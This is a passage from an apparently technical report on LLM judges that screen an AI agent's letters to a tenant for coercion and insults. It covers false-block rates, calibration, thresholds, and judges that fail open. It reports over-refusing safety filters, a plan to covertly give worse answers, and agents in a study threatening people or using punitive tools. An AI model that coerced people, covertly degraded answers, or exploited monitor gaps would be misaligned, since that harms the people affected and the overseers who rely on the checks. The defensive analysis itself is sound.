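In a letter to Dana, the equivalent might be, "We appreciate that budgeting does not come naturally to people like you." The words are polite, but the sentence is contemptuous, so the rubric counts it as toxic. The HateCheck results suggest that a classifier would often miss such lines and that a larger guard model would catch more of them. These results are only a rough guide, because HateCheck's implicit cases demean whole groups rather than one person.

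A low miss rate can be misleading. PolyGuard missed less than 1% of implicit hate but flagged 61% of the harmless cases. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above the harmless cases, regardless of the threshold for flagging. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English and the larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.84. These scores are close, so most of the difference in their miss rates comes from how readily each system flags a text.

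### What users of a filtered chatbot said

False blocks can also change what people talk about. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) asked 30 volunteers to discuss identity with two versions of a chatbot, and analysed the answers of 27. The first version replaced any reply that Perspective scored at 0.35 or higher with "I don't know." A Perspective score is the probability that a text is toxic, not how offensive it is, so this filter blocked many replies that were more likely harmless than toxic.

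In the second version, users could override the filter for scores between 0.35 and 0.7. The system showed them the phrase that had triggered the filter and asked whether they wanted to see the reply, then whether to filter similar replies in future. Users chose to see the reply every time. They adjusted the filter for later messages in 68% of cases, declined in 15% and postponed the decision in 17%. The filter intervened an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 in the first version.

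Users rated the version with the override easier to use, scoring it 66.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, compared with 58.9. Several described the default message as frustrating, and one "felt stonewalled by the responses". Another got so many "I don't know" replies about race and LGBT rights that they mostly talked about class instead. However, users found it harder to change the chatbot's responses in the version with the override. The researchers suggest the override may have raised expectations that the chatbot did not meet.

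The volunteers all worked at Google DeepMind, and the researchers set the threshold low to make the filter step in often. The results therefore don't show how often a normal filter would annoy people. They do support showing the property manager which words triggered a block and letting them release the draft. But the chatbot's users chose what they themselves would read, whereas a property manager who overrides the gate chooses what Dana will read.

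### Threats as one part of toxicity

Toxicity datasets and classifiers often include threats as one label among several. Perspective, for example, has separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. When threats make up a small part of a test set, overall recall can be high even if the judge misses all of them.

Perspective's separate threat score does not cover draft B, because B threatens no violence. Polite threats like B also appear to have no published toxicity or threat scores. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset that pairs coercive messages with similarly worded harmless ones, so researchers have had little data to test on.

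Even a perfect toxicity judge should pass B, because B insults nobody. A toxicity threshold low enough to block B would probably block C too, since C mentions the unpaid rent and the possible court case more bluntly than B mentions Dana's employer.

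## How accurate judges are on coercion

No published study appears to have measured how often a judge catches polite threats like draft B while passing lawful notices like draft C. The closest evidence concerns manipulation in chatbot replies and conversations, threats between AI agents, and advice that helps someone exploit a partner. In most of these tests, the judges caught nearly all the harmful texts but also flagged many harmless ones. In courtroom dialogue, large models missed many harmful texts but flagged few harmless ones.

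### Manipulation and insults under the same judges

A judge's accuracy on two harms is hard to compare when the figures come from different studies, because the texts, models and scales differ. Luo used the same three models (a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus) to score chatbot replies from 0 to 2 for each of five harms, including insulting behaviour and mental manipulation. The replies came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large dataset in which people had marked model replies as safe or harmful and named the type of harm. Each harm had its own test set, with half risky and half safe replies.

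Luo's results give accuracy and recall, but not the false-block rate. With equal numbers of risky and safe replies, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe replies that the judge passes, so the missing figure follows:

false-block rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

On manipulation, GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.760, which gives a false-block rate of 1 + 1.00 − 1.52 = 0.48. It caught every manipulative reply but also flagged about half of the safe ones. On insults, it had a recall of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.800, which gives a false-block rate of 0.31. The table gives the false-block rates for all three models working alone, with a second judge, and after a debate.

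| Judge | Manipulation: one judge | Manipulation: two judges | Manipulation: debate | Insults: one judge | Insults: two judges | Insults: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 41% | 34% | 75% | 36% | 18% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 43% | 71% | 31% | 32% | 60% |
| Qwen-Plus | 64% | 53% | 90% | 51% | 28% | 73% |

Each model wrongly flagged more safe replies for manipulation than for insults, whichever method it used. Recall was high, at 94% to 100% for manipulation and 90% to 100% for insults, so the judges' problem with manipulation was almost entirely that they blocked safe replies.

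In the two-judge version, the second judge reads the first one's score and reasons before giving its own, and the final score is a weighted average (70% for the first judge, 30% for the second). This cut false blocks for manipulation by 5 to 11 percentage points. It roughly halved false blocks for insults with DeepSeek and Qwen-Plus but made no difference with GPT-4o-mini.

Every model did worse with debate. In this setup, one debater argues that the reply is risky and another that it is safe, for up to two rounds, and a judge then scores the reply several times. This takes at least seven model calls. With Qwen-Plus, debate flagged 90% of the safe replies for manipulation. A model told to argue that a text is manipulative can probably always find something to point to, since most advice tries to influence the reader.

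Asking each judge ten times and taking the majority verdict didn't help much either. Luo found false-block rates for manipulation of 42%, 43% and 64%, close to those for a single call, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes each time.

A list of phrases such as "you don't have a choice" and "if you really loved me" had the opposite weakness. Everything it flagged was manipulative, but it found only 14% of the manipulative replies.

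Manipulation was not the hardest of the five harms to judge. GPT-4o-mini working alone had a false-block rate of 19% for privacy violations, 40% for discrimination and 54% for psychological harm. A privacy violation usually leaves specific text, such as a name or an address, while psychological harm depends on how the reader reacts. Manipulation is closer to psychological harm in this respect.

The sample was small. Luo reports 200 risky and 200 safe replies in each test set, but the results fit 100 of each. Every model's recall for manipulation and insults is a whole percentage, whereas 200 risky replies should have produced some half percentages too. If there were only 100 safe replies, the true gap between GPT-4o-mini's two false-block rates could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The version of the study Luo presented at a language-processing conference in 2026 repeats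 the stated sample size and DeepSeek's accuracy figures but omits recall for the separate harms, so the rates above depend on the December 2025 version.

Manipulation is also only a proxy for coercion. The middle score on Luo's scale covers language that is "subtly directive" or "implicitly pressuring", and Draft C would probably get at least that score. A narrower question about threats might produce fewer false blocks. But Luo's safe replies were chatbot answers to a wide range of requests, and probably few of them resembled a lawful notice of court action, so a set with many drafts like C could easily produce more false blocks.

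### How often people agree about threats

Smith and colleagues also measured how often people agree with a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and with each other about threats between agents. They recruited 247 people to read 300 transcripts and answer the same yes/no questions as the judge. To compare people with each other, they had two people read each of 53 transcripts. The table gives the share of matching answers, with kappa in brackets.

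| Question | A person and the judge | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent express a threat? | 82% (0.53) | 77% (0.39) |
| Did the agent try to persuade? | 75% (0.47) | 58% (0.17) |

People agreed with the judge more often than they agreed with each other. They also recognised threats more easily than persuasion, which supports asking about coercion separately from any broader question about pressure or influence.

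The 82% overstates how well people and the judge agreed on threats, because most transcripts contained none and those are easier to agree on. If people and the judge flagged threats equally often, a kappa of 0.53 implies that each saw a threat in about a quarter of the transcripts. On that assumption, when one saw a threat, the other agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 88% when one saw none. When one of two people saw a threat, the other person agreed only about 54% of the time.

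As with toxicity, label errors limit any judge's score. Suppose each person answers correctly with the same probability, whether or not there is a threat, and their errors are independent. Two people agree 77% of the time if each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would match a single person's answers only about 87% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a judge that matches people 82% of the time would be right about 94% of the time.

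These estimates are rough. With only 53 transcripts, the true agreement between two people could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. For persuasion, the same calculation gives a perfect judge a score of 70%, yet Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75%, so either the sample was unrepresentative or the assumptions are wrong. People's errors are probably not independent, since several readers are likely to miss the same carefully worded threat. A judge could miss it too and still agree with them.

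If a judge seems to agree with one labeller 95% of the time on hard cases, that is reason for suspicion, because the labeller may have seen the judge's verdict first, or the cases may be easy. A better standard would be to have several people label each draft and discuss their disagreements. In Smith and colleagues' study, when both people gave the same answer to a yes/no question, the judge agreed with them 84% of the time. That figure covers all four of the study's questions, including two less reliable ones about refusals and changed proposals.

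A clearer rubric might also raise the limit. Smith and colleagues read 48 of the disagreements between people and the study's automated scorers. They attributed only 12 to clear errors by the scorers and almost all the others to ambiguities in the instructions. In six of the 12 errors, the persuasion scorer had labelled threats or punitive actions as persuasion techniques. A manipulation question added to the rubric will therefore probably pick up some threats, so a "yes" to it is not evidence that the draft contains no coercion.

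People might agree more if they also apply the rubric's test of what the sender has a right to do, because they can check the lease for a definite answer. They might also agree less, because they could interpret the lease differently. Nobody seems to have measured which happens.

### Penalties imposed through tools

A judge that recognised every threat would still miss coercion that never appears in a message. When Smith and colleagues told agents to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. But in the three settings where one agent reviewed another's work, each model used a punitive tool in about a quarter of its runs.

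The Claude models did this only in code review, almost always by logging the review as a release blocker, a record that holds up a software release until someone resolves it. Smith and colleagues describe this as a routine step that is "at most ambiguously coercive", so it is weak evidence that the Claude models were coercing anyone. But it shows that a model can burden others through its actions even when its messages contain no threats.

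Three other models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6) made threats in nearly every run, and in 64% to 91% of runs they also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person. A gate that read their messages could catch the threats, but blocking a message would not undo the action.

The list of recent actions the judge receives with the rubric helps only if the agent sends a draft. If the agent refers Dana's account to a debt collector and writes nothing, the gate never runs. To cover such cases, a builder has to check calls to the tools that can affect a tenant, such as those that change an account, charge a fee or control the heating. The builder can use the same coercion question for a tool call as for a letter, provided the judge's input includes the agent's reason for making the call.

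### A gate for relationship manipulation

Tan and colleagues built and tested a gate for a related harm, in which an agent helps its user manipulate someone in a relationship. A small local model, Llama 3.2, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how much it helped with manipulation and, separately, on how far it supported a continuing scheme, for example by planning repeated messages. It also marked which manipulative tactics the answer contained.

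The gate blocked an answer if either score was 2 or more, or if the judge marked any high-risk tactic. A score of 1, for mild risk, did not trigger a block by itself. The gate replaced each blocked answer with a short refusal that recommended honest and respectful communication. Under this rule, a good result on one measure can't cancel a bad result on another, as it can with LiteLLM's weighted average.

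The benchmark's 110 prompts came from 55 imagined attackers and 55 imagined victims. Without a safeguard, the judge found harmful help in 39 answers, all but one of them to attackers. A general instruction to be safe reduced this number only to 34. According to the researchers, the instruction often softened an answer's wording but left the manipulative strategy in place. With the gate, the judge found no harmful answers.

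That zero has two problems. The first is that GPT-4o-mini both decided which answers to block and scored the ones that were left. If it misses a kind of manipulation, it will let the answer through and then score it as harmless. The harmful count therefore had to fall to about zero however accurate the judge was, except where its verdicts were inconsistent.

The second problem is that the main test specified to the gate which prompts came from attackers, and the gate let every answer to a victim through unchecked. It therefore couldn't wrongly block those answers, but it also can't be the reason the one harmful answer to a victim disappeared. Either the agent wrote a different answer the second time or the judge gave a different verdict.

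Tan and colleagues partly addressed both problems. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, score the answers again:

| Condition | Harmful answers according to GPT-4o-mini | Harmful answers according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.5% | 36.4% |
| General safety instruction | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Gate | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4's rates appear to cover all 110 prompts, although the study presents them as covering only the attackers' prompts. For example, it reports that 48.2% of the answers without a safeguard were protective, which matches 53 out of 110 but no whole number out of 55. The table therefore uses GPT-4o-mini's overall rates rather than its 69% and 60% for attackers alone.

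GPT-5.4's zero is better evidence than GPT-4o-mini's, because GPT-5.4 had no part in deciding what to block. It suggests that GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper and weaker model, caught everything GPT-5.4 would have called harmful. But under the safety instruction, GPT-4o-mini judged 34 answers harmful and GPT-5.4 judged 20 harmful, so they disagreed on at least 14. GPT-4o-mini may have been too strict about softened answers, or GPT-5.4 too lenient, and there is no way to tell which without human labels for those answers.

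The researchers also ran the gate without telling it who was asking. It then blocked 38 answers to attackers and one to a victim, who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The answer explained how such language isolates people, and the judge marked the answer as containing the tactic it explained. A gate on rent letters could make the same mistake with draft D, which quotes a threat to withdraw it.

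One false block in 55 is a rate of 1.8%, though with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%. Even 10% is far below the 48% of safe replies that the same model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged for manipulation in Luo's test. The two studies used different texts and asked different questions, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The comparison still suggests that a judge's false-block rate depends heavily on the rubric and the texts, and that a high rate in one test doesn't rule a model out.

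Other checks in the study provide less information about false blocks. Neither judge found harm in answers to 30 ordinary questions about relationships, but Tan and colleagues did not run the gate on those answers, and it could still have blocked some because of a tactic label. On 169 examples from a fraud benchmark, the gate reduced the number of harmful answers from 163 to 0. However, every example involved an attacker, so a gate that blocked everything would have had the same result.

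The gate also let through a doubtful answer to a user who wrote that the other person was "pulling away" and asked how to regain control of the conversation. The answer was not openly coercive, but it partly supported the user's aim of controlling the other person. The researchers call this a near miss.

It is also unclear whether people would agree with the judge. Three people labelled 60 of the answers, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.90 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.49 on whether it was harmful. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on harm 81% of the time. The study does not report how well they agreed with GPT-4o-mini, and none of the 60 answers had been through the gate.

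### Manipulation in dialogue

Researchers have also tested models on conversations between people. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. The paper defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Threats can meet this definition, but so can much ordinary persuasion. Agreement among the labellers was 0.60 (kappa).

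The models available then flagged far too many dialogues as manipulative. Of 899 dialogues that all three people had called harmless, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 (35%) and Llama-2-13B flagged 879 (98%). The researchers found that models often mistook swearing and other general toxicity for manipulation. A judge that makes this mistake would mark draft A as coercive because it is rude. Blocking A would still be correct, but the agent would get the wrong reason.

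Harmless dialogues were also much more common in the original films than in the finished dataset. To find material to label, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 search all the scripts, then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. Only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34%.

Of the 11 manipulation techniques in the dataset, intimidation is the closest to coercion. GPT-4 Turbo again had high recall but many false alarms. It found 86% of the dialogues that people had labelled as intimidation, but fewer than half of the dialogues it labelled as intimidation had that label from people.

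RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, found only 33% of the manipulative dialogues in MentalManip after training on ToxiChat, a toxicity dataset. After training on MentalManip itself, it found 90%, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless dialogues.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several on the film dialogues, on conversations from web videos that they collected themselves, and on exchanges in court. They also trained small models on each set, adding synthetic dialogues and explanations written by Llama 3 70B.

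The table gives recall first, then the false-block rate, which here means the share of harmless dialogues that a model flagged. The false-block rates follow from the reported accuracy, recall and size of each test set.

| Judge | Films | Web videos | Courtroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% / 80% | 94% / 85% | 46% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% / 64% | 71% / 57% | 40% / 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% / 61% | 94% / 84% | 21% / 4% |
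| Phi-3.5-mini, trained | 86% / 44% | 83% / 23% | 80% / 4% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained | 90% / 47% | 90% / 43% | 99% / 21% |

GPT-5 Chat flagged at least 80% of the harmless dialogues from films and from web videos. Its accuracy on the films was still 73%, because most of the test dialogues were manipulative. Flagging every dialogue would have given an accuracy of 69%. A judge with the same error rates would be unusable for screening an agent's drafts, because most of those drafts are harmless and it would flag at least 80% of the harmless ones.

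These tests should have been fairly easy in one respect, since all the human labellers had agreed on the film and web-video dialogues used. Across the whole web-video set, kappa among the labellers was only 0.52. Some of the false alarms may be due to the broad definition that Gao and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, gave their labellers. A model that applied it literally could flag any attempt to win someone over, whereas a person is more likely to make an unspoken exception for normal conversation.

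Training helped the small models learn where people draw that line. The trained Phi-3.5-mini flagged 23% of the harmless web-video dialogues, compared with 85% for GPT-5 Chat, but its recall was 11 percentage points lower. The comparison favours the small models because they trained on dialogues from the same source, labelled by the same people, while the large models had only a prompt. The result gives builders a reason to collect labelled drafts, but it doesn't support using a small model without this training.

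Without training, small models gave erratic results. MiniCPM3-4B flagged about 97% of the harmless film dialogues. Qwen2.5-3B had a recall of 62% and a false-block rate of 36% on the films. Asking it to reason step by step might look like a harmless improvement to the prompt, but it cut these rates to 15% and 6%, so the model missed most of the manipulation.

The courtroom results are the most worrying for a gate on rent letters. The large models flagged hardly any harmless exchanges but missed more than half of the manipulative ones. They may treat pressure as normal in court, where lawyers are supposed to press witnesses. If so, they might also treat it as normal in a landlord's letter, and the gate would let B through. This is a guess, because the test set had only 208 exchanges and speech in court differs from a letter in many ways.

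Builders can't predict from the existing tests whether a particular judge will block too many letters like C or miss too many like B. The same model, GPT-5 Chat, flagged too much in the film test and too little in the court test. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) added 220 conversations from reality shows, but each has more than two speakers, while a rent letter has one writer and usually one reader.

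## Blocked drafts, the cost of false blocks, and the threshold

The harm from wrongly blocking a letter like C depends on what the gate does with it. If a person looks at the letter within minutes, the mistake does little harm, but if the gate discards the letter, Dana may first hear about the court case from the court. A builder should therefore decide what happens to blocked drafts before setting the threshold for blocking them.

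### What can follow a block

The table shows five possible responses, applied to draft B, which the gate should block, and draft C, which it should send.

| Response | After a correct block of B | After a false block of C |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and send nothing | Dana gets no threat, but no reminder either | Dana gets no warning of the court claim |
| Send a fixed safe message | Dana gets a bland request to call the office | Dana gets the same request, without the sum or the deadline |
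| Rewrite with the judge's reasons | The agent can remove the line about the employer | The agent may remove the notice of court action |
| Write a fresh draft | The new draft may or may not contain a threat | The new draft probably mentions court again, and the judge may block it again |
| Ask a person | The reviewer stops the letter | The reviewer sends the letter after a delay |

Guardrails AI, a software library for checking what models write, offers several of these ready-made. It can ask the model to try again, quoting the reason for the failure, up to a limit the builder sets. It can also return nothing, or correct the text by a fixed rule, which in the documentation's example changes "damn you!" to "you!".

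Deleting the offending words would work no better on B. Without its last sentence, the letter would end "We would much rather keep this between ourselves", which still hints at a threat, and it would no longer mention the rent. Guardrails AI has another option that applies the fixed correction first, checks the result, and prompts the model for a rewrite only if the corrected text fails. The second check would catch the remaining hint only if the judge flagged it.

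### What a false block costs

The harm from a false block is easiest to estimate when blocked drafts go to human review. The review takes a couple of minutes of someone's time and delays the letter until that person is free. A false block that leads to a refusal does more harm, because the work stops until somebody notices. If the lease requires written notice before a claim, the manager may have to start the notice period again.

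The harm from a rewrite is harder to see. Suppose the judge wrongly calls C a threat and the agent replaces it with "Please pay your October rent when you can." The judge passes the new letter, Dana receives it, and the logs record a successful correction. But the manager now wrongly believes that Dana has been notified of court action.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company had planned to give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier models, without telling the user. After an outcry, it decided to send such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Fable's other safety filters also switched users to the weaker model by mistake, even for the question "What is protein?" IlSoftware.it's *Claude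 Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a switch, but an immunologist set off the filters with standard cancer terminology. Users could report these mistakes because they could see the switch. A gate that rewrites letters should likewise show the manager both the original and the rewrite.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated a chatbot's responses to requests that could be innocent or malicious. Answering in general terms, without usable details, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive assigned to each person, innocent or malicious, made almost no difference.

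Based on that result, the manager will probably react better to a block if the gate offers a usable alternative. The result doesn't support sending Dana a vague letter, because a chatbot user can see that an answer is incomplete and ask again, while Dana can't know that an earlier draft gave a deadline.

### 10,000 drafts, 1% of them harmful

Suppose the agent writes 10,000 drafts, 100 of them (1%) harmful. The judge is GPT-4o-mini working alone, and its error rates are derived from Luo's tests. On manipulation, the proxy for coercion, it has a recall of 100% and a false-block rate of 48%. On insults, the proxy for toxicity, it has a recall of 91% and a false-block rate of 31%. The table treats the two harms separately, each with 100 harmful drafts and 9,900 acceptable ones.

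| | Coercion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts stopped | 100 | 91 |
| Harmful drafts missed | 0 | 9 |
| Acceptable drafts blocked | 4,752 | 3,069 |
| Precision | 2.1% | 2.9% |

About 49 of every 50 blocks for coercion would be mistakes. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each blocked draft would need 162 hours to check them all.

To find out how good the judge would have to be, we can turn the definition of precision around:

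false-block rate = recall × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

For half of all blocks to be correct at a recall of 90%, the false-block rate has to be 0.9 × (0.01 / 0.99), or about 0.9%. The gate would then stop 90 harmful drafts and 90 acceptable ones. The coercion judge's false-block rate is more than 50 times that.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on measuring defences against deception, gives a similar example. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, it can wrongly interfere with only 0.1% of harmless interactions if it is to match that precision. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, since people rarely know the true one. For the coercion judge, precision would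 be about 0.2% if one draft in 1,000 were harmful and 10% if one in 20 were.

### Why ordinary letters may be easier

These totals are probably too pessimistic. Most of what a property manager's agent writes concerns boilers, keys and viewing times, and a judge has little reason to block it. Test sets often include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. *Evaluating Deception* notes that false-alarm rates measured on deliberately difficult harmless cases may overstate the rate in typical traffic.

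*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large the difference can be. The researchers put spoken questions to Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts both sound and text. It refused 1.2% of the questions in a general benchmark but 21.6% of harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones, such as how to obtain an official bank statement rather than how to fake one. Adding a defensive prompt raised these rates to 2.6% and 63.6%. Testing only on general questions would have made the prompt seem almost free of side effects.

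These figures describe a chatbot's refusals, but a judge's blocks could show the same pattern. Suppose 5% of acceptable drafts are borderline, like C, and the judge blocks 48% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block about 426 acceptable drafts instead of 4,752, and precision would be 19%. More than half of the false blocks would still fall on borderline letters, which often have legal consequences.

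### Two tests joined by "or"

A gate that screens for coercion and toxicity blocks any draft that fails either test. If the tests' errors are independent, 0.52 × 0.69, or 36%, of acceptable drafts pass both. The gate blocks the other 64%, or about 6,300 of every 9,900 acceptable drafts.

The errors are probably not independent. For example, the judge may flag a blunt letter about arrears as both coercive and insulting. The combined rate would be 48% if every draft that wrongly failed the toxicity test also wrongly failed the coercion test, and 79% if no draft wrongly failed both.

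Blocking only drafts that fail both tests would reduce false blocks to about 15% if the tests are independent, but drafts A and B each fail only one test, so even a perfect pair of tests would let both through. The builder has to keep blocking drafts that fail either test and make each test more selective about what it flags. To keep the combined false-block rate at 0.9%, each test can wrongly block only about 0.45% of acceptable drafts.

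### Acceptable drafts at most risk

**Warnings.** The earlier warning that Dana's housing benefit may stop contains an instruction, a condition and an unwelcome consequence, as a threat does.

**Lawful notices.** C mentions a court, a deadline and a debt. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard model for compliance questions, found that adding penal terms to neutral questions sharply increased false alarms in a model without task-specific training. On 238 harmless compliance texts, a comparison system flagged 85. The trained model flagged one, and it caught 363 of 369 violations. False-alarm rates near the 0.9% target therefore look achievable with training on closely matched examples, though one error in 238 is compatible with a true rate above 2%.

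**Advice to victims.** Suppose Dana asks the agent what to do about a flatmate who threatens to spread rumours unless Dana moves out. A useful reply has to describe the threat. Tan and colleagues' gate blocked only one answer to a victim, and it was a reply of this kind.

**Refusals followed by a safe explanation.** Lin and colleagues also checked the judge they used, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether models' responses were unsafe. They had people label 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts.

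| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the responses (kappa 0.81). In all 43 false alarms, the model refused a harmful request, then explained the danger, gave advice on prevention or suggested a legitimate alternative. The researchers concluded that the judge had reacted to the topic. A property manager's agent might write, "We can't change the locks while your flatmate is away. That could be an unlawful eviction, and the council can advise you both." A judge with the same weakness could block that reply for mentioning an eviction.

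The judge missed 1.6% of the unsafe responses and flagged 13.7% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 drafts were harmful, it would stop 98 of the 100 harmful drafts and block 1,356 acceptable ones. Its precision would be 7% despite the high kappa, meaning only 7% of the blocked drafts would be harmful.

**Records and quotations.** Müller (2025), a user of Microsoft's support forum, reported that a self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions that clinicians had to document. A property manager's agent would have the same problem forwarding a tenant's account of being threatened.

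Even strong guard models flag some harmless text because it contains alarming words. In a test of over-blocking, the guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) missed 3.3% of the unsafe prompts but flagged 9% of the harmless ones, whose wording sounded dangerous.

A harmful message can also cause the harmless ones that follow it to be blocked. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* warns that its Granite Guardian filter reads the whole chat history, so once a conversation includes a flagged message, every later message fails. That filter screens what users write, but a judge that receives earlier letters could behave the same way. If the judge had missed B last week, it might now block D, the apology for B, and every rent reminder after that. The prompt should mark the earlier letters as context and tell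 the judge to assess only the new draft. A builder can test this by putting B in the history of an ordinary letter and checking whether that letter passes.

### Deriving the threshold

If the judge returns a probability of harm, the builder can calculate the blocking threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a draft is harmful, c how much worse it is to block an acceptable draft than to send it, and m how much worse it is to send a harmful draft than to block it.

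- Sending the draft has an expected cost of p × m.
- Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c.

Blocking is cheaper when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

block when p > c / (c + m)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the same rule to documents that an attacker may have planted for a model to read. If a miss is as bad as a false block, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 17% if a miss is 5 times as bad, and to 5% if a miss is 20 times as bad.

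Suppose a false block costs the property manager £10 in delay and extra work, and a coercive letter costs £990 because it might lead to a complaint and compensation. The threshold for coercion is then 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. An insulting letter might cost £90 in apologies and goodwill, which gives a threshold of 10%. These sums are invented, but they show why the two harms need separate thresholds. The screen should block a draft with a 5% chance of being coercive but let through one with a 5% chance of being insulting. The cost of a false block may also differ between the two tests, because the coercion test is more likely to stop a letter with a legal deadline.

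Separate thresholds for coercion and insult ignore the combined risk when a draft could be both. For example, a draft with a 0.8% chance of being coercive and an 8% chance of being insulting falls below both thresholds, but the expected cost of sending it is about £15 (£7.90 + £7.20), while the expected cost of blocking it is only about £9. A gate with usable probabilities for both harms can add their expected costs.

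The rule also works for a judge that returns only yes or no, with the judge's precision as the probability that a flagged draft is harmful. In the example of 10,000 drafts, the coercion test makes about 48 false blocks for each harmful draft it stops, so blocking the drafts it flags is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 48 times as bad as a false block. For the toxicity test, the ratio is 34.

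Human review adds a third choice. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* gives each review a cost, because otherwise the best policy would be to refer everything. If a review costs a and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest choice when p is between a / m and 1 − a / c. At £1 per review, a person should see every draft whose chance of being coercive is between about 0.1% and 90%. The gate should send anything below that range and block anything above it.

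So when reviews are a small burden, the gate should rarely block a draft without one. An average draft has a 1% chance of being harmful, ten times the limit for sending it unreviewed, so the judge has to be accurate enough to bring the estimated chance below 0.1% for most acceptable drafts. Otherwise, the reviewers will have to read nearly everything. As their queue grows, each review also delays other letters, which raises a.

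### Scores that mean what they say

The rule works only if the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the drafts scored at 5% are harmful. A rubric score of 60 out of 100 can't be treated as a 60% probability of harm until someone has checked how often drafts with that score are harmful.

Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models on this measure and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying texts but had less reliable confidence scores. The best-calibrated model had an average error of 8.75 percentage points. The error may be smaller among low scores, but an average that large makes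 a threshold of 1% hard to trust.

Some judges rarely give scores in the middle of the scale. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two kinds of guard model for text and images. One kind wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes almost nothing. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. The other kind gave only a label, and its calibration error was 4.3%, which simple rescaling reduced to 1.5%. Reasoning may improve a judge's verdicts but make its scores useless for setting a threshold.

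Other products provide no score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) left out measures that depend on scores because many commercial guardrails, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, did not provide them. With such a product, the builder can use only the settings the provider offers.

Even a calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes, which *Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies as the assumption that fails in practice. Suppose a builder calibrates the judge on a test set in which half the drafts are harmful, then uses it where 1% are. If the two kinds of draft are otherwise the same as before, the correction uses odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

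new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 50% means odds of 1. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 1/99, a true probability of 1%. The 1% threshold for coercion therefore corresponds to a score of 50% from this judge. Setting the threshold at a score of 1% would block far too many acceptable drafts.

A builder who doesn't trust the probabilities can set a limit on false blocks instead. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) did this for a guardrail on agents' replies. The study scored 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold so that at most three (1.6%) would trigger an alert. It then counted false alerts on 192 other legitimate replies. This method needs no harmful examples or calibrated probabilities, only scores that put harmful drafts above most acceptable ones. But it doesn't measure recall, so the builder still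 needs examples like B to find out how many harmful drafts the threshold misses.

### When the judge fails or times out

Developers also have to decide what happens to a draft when the judge returns no verdict. Microsoft's filter for models on its Azure service fails open, as LiteLLM's judge does by default. According to Microsoft, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the normal success code, with an error message in a separate field, so software that checks only the code will treat unscreened text as screened.

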